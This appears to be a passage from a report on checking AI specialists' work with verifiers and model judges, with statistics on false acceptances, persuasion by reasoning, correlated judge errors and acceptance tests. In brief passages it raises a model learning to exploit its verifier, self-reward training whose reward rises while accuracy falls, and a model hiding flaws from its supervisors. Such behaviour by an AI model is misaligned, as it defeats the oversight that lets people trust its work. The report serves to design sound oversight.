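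Programs that compare a final answer with a reference tend to err by rejecting correct answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers, often because the format is unfamiliar. On general science questions, they reject about half or more of the correct answers.

Language models that judge work tend to accept too much, and some have approved a response consisting of a single colon. Training a model as a verifier doesn't necessarily prevent this. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of verifiers that write out their judgments, in which simple patterns fooled them in up to 77.9% of cases, whether or not they had been fine-tuned. Verifiers that output only a score were much harder to fool. This matters if the specialist will train against the verifier, because it could learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

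The parent model requires no extra training, and any developer who tests for erosion needs it anyway. But it can be lenient, as HuatuoGPT-o1-8B's parent was when it approved most of the known medical failures. Some evidence favors using a model from another family. Lu and colleagues found that post-training improved models' checking of other families' solutions but not of their own.

Someone choosing among general models should test them on the kind of work they will check. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 models judged whether long outputs met specific written requirements. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 came fifth. On records of coding agents' work, which were about seven times as long, GPT-5.4 came first with 89.4%. Human annotators had similar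 scores, averaging 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding records.

Smaller models' scores varied more between domains. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 89.3% on the reports, only five points behind the leader, but 70.8% on coding. Scores also varied within a domain. For coding work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88% on requirements about planning and 72% on those about using tools. A developer who chose it for its overall score of 83% might not notice that it often misjudges tool use.

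### A second reviewer for code and for documents

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a model's reviews of its own work with reviews by other models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each. Reviewers then listed the problems they found. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of reported problems that matched planted errors and the share of planted errors found.

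| Work reviewed | Same model in a new session | GPT-5.4 with the same information | GPT-5.4 also given the original request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7 | 29.8 | 37.2 |
| Documents | 24.5 | 40.7 | 42.1 |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7 | 25.8 | 15.4 |

The model that produced the work reviewed code better than GPT-5.4 did, but GPT-5.4 reviewed documents better. On documents, every setup with a different model as reviewer beat every setup with the same model. Song suggests that a model's familiarity with its own programming patterns helps it review code, while documents benefit from a reviewer with different expectations about what is complete and consistent.

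Song used only ten items of each kind and gives no margins of error for these scores, so the reversal might not hold for other work. Language may also have affected the reversal. All the work was in Korean, but in the first run, 20 of the 30 same-model reviews were in English. The matching program compared words in the reviews with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have missed some correct findings in the English reviews. That could have lowered the same model's score more on documents than on code.

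Across all three kinds of work, the two reviewers did not differ significantly when they had the same information, but they found different errors. Together, one review by each model found 85 of the 150 planted errors (57%), while two reviews by the same model found 64 (43%).

But the advantage may come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. The mixed pair found only 4 percentage points more of the errors than two GPT-5.4 reviews did (95% interval from 2 points fewer to 10 points more). The same model also found 56 errors in one run and 29 in another, and the 85 comes from a pairing that used its best run. Other mixed pairings found as few as 45% of the errors.

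Even the mixed pair missed 65 errors. In the run behind the headline figure, the same model found 37% of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 43%. Together they found 57%, but they would have found about 64% if their misses had been independent, so they overlooked many of the same errors.

Asking for another review in the same conversation gave an F1 of 21.7, compared with 28.6 for a new session. It was the only setup that differed significantly from the new session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from another developer, did no better than the original model. Some of the other models' false alarms were claims that real tools or features did not exist, which may reflect gaps in their training data. A reviewer with less information about recent developments than the specialist can therefore reject correct work.

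### How written reasoning sways a judge

A checker that sees the specialist's reasoning has more to examine, but persuasive reasoning can also lead it to accept a wrong answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), ten models judged answers by Qwen3-8B, once with only the answer and once with the reasoning as well. Qwen3-8B answered 23% of 500 trivia questions correctly. The table shows the percentages of wrong answers and of right answers that four of the judges accepted, calculated from the published shares.

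| Judge | Wrong: answer only | Wrong: with reasoning | Right: answer only | Right: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 86 | 84 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 89 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 91 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 91 | 56 |

The reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's overall acceptance rate from 58% to 88%, even though fewer than a quarter of the answers were correct. With the reasoning, it accepted 86% of wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter.

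The results only partly support Tu and colleagues' conclusion that strong judges can use reasoning as evidence. DeepSeek-V3.1's balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 73% to 76%. Claude's raw accuracy rose from 76% to 84%, but its balanced accuracy fell from 81% to 74% because it rejected many more correct answers.

Qwen3-8B was judging its own answers, but having just written an answer apparently had little effect on whether the model accepted it. In another test, it accepted 61.4% of answers when it judged each one immediately after writing it, and 61.7% when it acted as a separate judge that could see the reasoning.

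Better-written reasoning can mislead strong judges too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied the answers and the reasoning, all the judges became more likely to accept wrong answers. Tu and colleagues also began Qwen3-8B's reasoning with four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, although the answers hadn't changed. The rate fell only to 39% when the sentences came at the end.

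The judges in these experiments gave their verdicts without writing any reasoning of their own, and a judge that works through the problem first may be harder to sway. A useful precaution is to ask the checker for two verdicts, one on the answer alone and one on the answer with the specialist's explanation. If it rejects the first but accepts the second, a person should look at the explanation.

### When two checkers make the same mistakes

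Suppose two checkers each accept 30% of wrong solutions, and a system uses a solution only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, both will accept 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the wrong solutions. If their errors are correlated, the share is

f² + ρf(1 − f)

where f is each checker's false positive rate and ρ is the correlation between their acceptances of wrong solutions. With f = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, or 19.5%. The second checker still helps, but more than twice as many wrong solutions get through as with independent errors.

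The last column of the table assumes that half of all solutions are right, that each checker accepts 90% of the right ones, and that the same correlation applies to them.

| Setup | Wrong solutions accepted | Wrong solutions on which the checkers disagree | Accepted solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 30% | – | 75% |
| Two, independent errors | 9% | 42% | 90% |
| Two, correlation of 0.5 | 19.5% | 21% | 81% |
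| Two, identical errors | 30% | 0% | 75% |

Correlation between the checkers' errors also reduces the number of wrong solutions on which they disagree. If people review only the disagreements, they will see half as many wrong solutions at a correlation of 0.5 as they would if the errors were independent.

Measured correlations are often high. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading models used as judges amount to about two effective votes. The figure comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this to an effective number of votes:

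effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For k = 9 judges, that gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18. With the same correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the majority vote.

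The correct label for each item was the majority view of 100 people, and people disagreed on many of the items. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on a test where the models chose the better of two responses, so ambiguous sentences probably aren't the whole explanation. These correlations cover errors on all items, not only acceptances of wrong solutions, so they can't simply replace ρ in the formula for two checkers.

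Newer models may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each model picked the better response 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. In a larger group of leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

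Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83, but the mixed group's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models alone. Adding a checker that makes different errors therefore helps only if it is also accurate enough.

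A low average correlation between checkers' votes doesn't guarantee safety, either. Hossain and colleagues constructed a case in which a subgroup of judges failed together. The correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 while the majority verdicts became less reliable. Anyone who combines checkers should therefore measure how often they jointly accept solutions labelled as wrong.

### Rules for accepting a checker

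Before testing a checker, an organization should decide how many false acceptances it can tolerate, based on the harm that one wrong solution can do. If a specialist produces 10,000 solutions a month and 10% are wrong, a checker with a false positive rate of 30% would accept 300 wrong solutions each month, while one with a rate of 1% would accept 10.

Showing that a rate is as low as 1% takes several hundred solutions that are known to be wrong. If the checker's true false positive rate is f, the chance that it rejects all of n independent wrong solutions is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for n = 300 gives

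f = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a checker accepts none of 300 wrong solutions, we can therefore be 95% confident that its false positive rate on such solutions is at most about 1%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of cases. One mistake in the test makes the required number much larger:

| Limit on the false positive rate | Wrong solutions needed if the checker accepts none | If it accepts one |
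|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

This bound applies only to the kind of error in the test. A checker that catches 300 arithmetic slips may still miss the false cosine identity every time. The cases must also be independent, so five similar mistakes on each of 60 problems count for much less than 300 independent cases. A test for a specialist should include many of the specialist's own recent mistakes and count each important type of error separately.

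A program that rejects everything would pass this test, so the rule also needs a minimum true positive rate. It needs a minimum valid-verdict rate as well, so that broken outputs aren't counted as rejections.

Some labelled cases should stay hidden from the people who train the checker and adjust its prompts. A checker that accepts 1% of wrong solutions on average still has about a 5% chance of rejecting all 300 wrong solutions in a test. If a developer tries 20 such checkers, each on a new set of cases, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 63%. Reusing a single set can be worse, because the developer may gradually fit the checker to it. The final test therefore needs cases that were not used to choose the checker. Mixing a few hidden cases into ordinary work can also reveal whether the checker gets worse between tests.

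The developer should repeat the test after every training change, even one that affects only the solver, because a better solver's mistakes are harder to catch. A new prompt, output limit or type of task can also change the results. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring again when the judges or the task change. They use about 100 trusted labels to choose how to combine votes, which is enough for that purpose but far too few to establish a 1% false positive rate.

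When two checkers disagree, a person should make the decision. People should also read a random sample of solutions that both accepted, because the checkers won't disagree when they both miss the same error. The reviewer needs enough time and knowledge to do better than the models, which the clinician in Recchia and colleagues' test did not do. Hard cases may require several experts, or one expert with access to references and a model's critique.

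### What the specialist's own verdict is worth

The best argument for self-verification is that the specialist is already running, so checking its own solution takes only one more request. It may also know the field better than any other available model, especially if the work depends on a rare programming language or recent research. Song's results on code fit this argument, though they come from a general model reviewing ten programs.

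Self-verification is also useful in training because it can provide feedback on far more solutions than people could label, as it did for DeepSeekMath-V2. But it still needs some outside correction. Gupta and Joshi describe methods that reward a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Another method rewarded the most common answer only if a proof checker confirmed it, and worked about as well as training with the true answers. In one study, using correct labels for 20% of the problems also prevented a collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems carefully instead of at random.

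The main argument against relying on self-verification alone is that a model can approve a wrong solution because of the same mistaken belief that led it to that solution. If training has also made the model more lenient, its acceptance rate will rise, and without outside labels this looks the same as an improvement in its work. A model that had learned to hide flaws from its supervisors could also approve those flaws.

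A specialist's rejections can still be valuable. The invented specialist solves 80% of problems and accepts 95% of its right solutions and 60% of its wrong ones. Before any check, a solution has a 20% chance of being wrong. A rejection raises that chance to 67%, which is a good reason to try again or ask a person. An acceptance lowers it only to 14%, so a solution that could do serious harm still needs another check.
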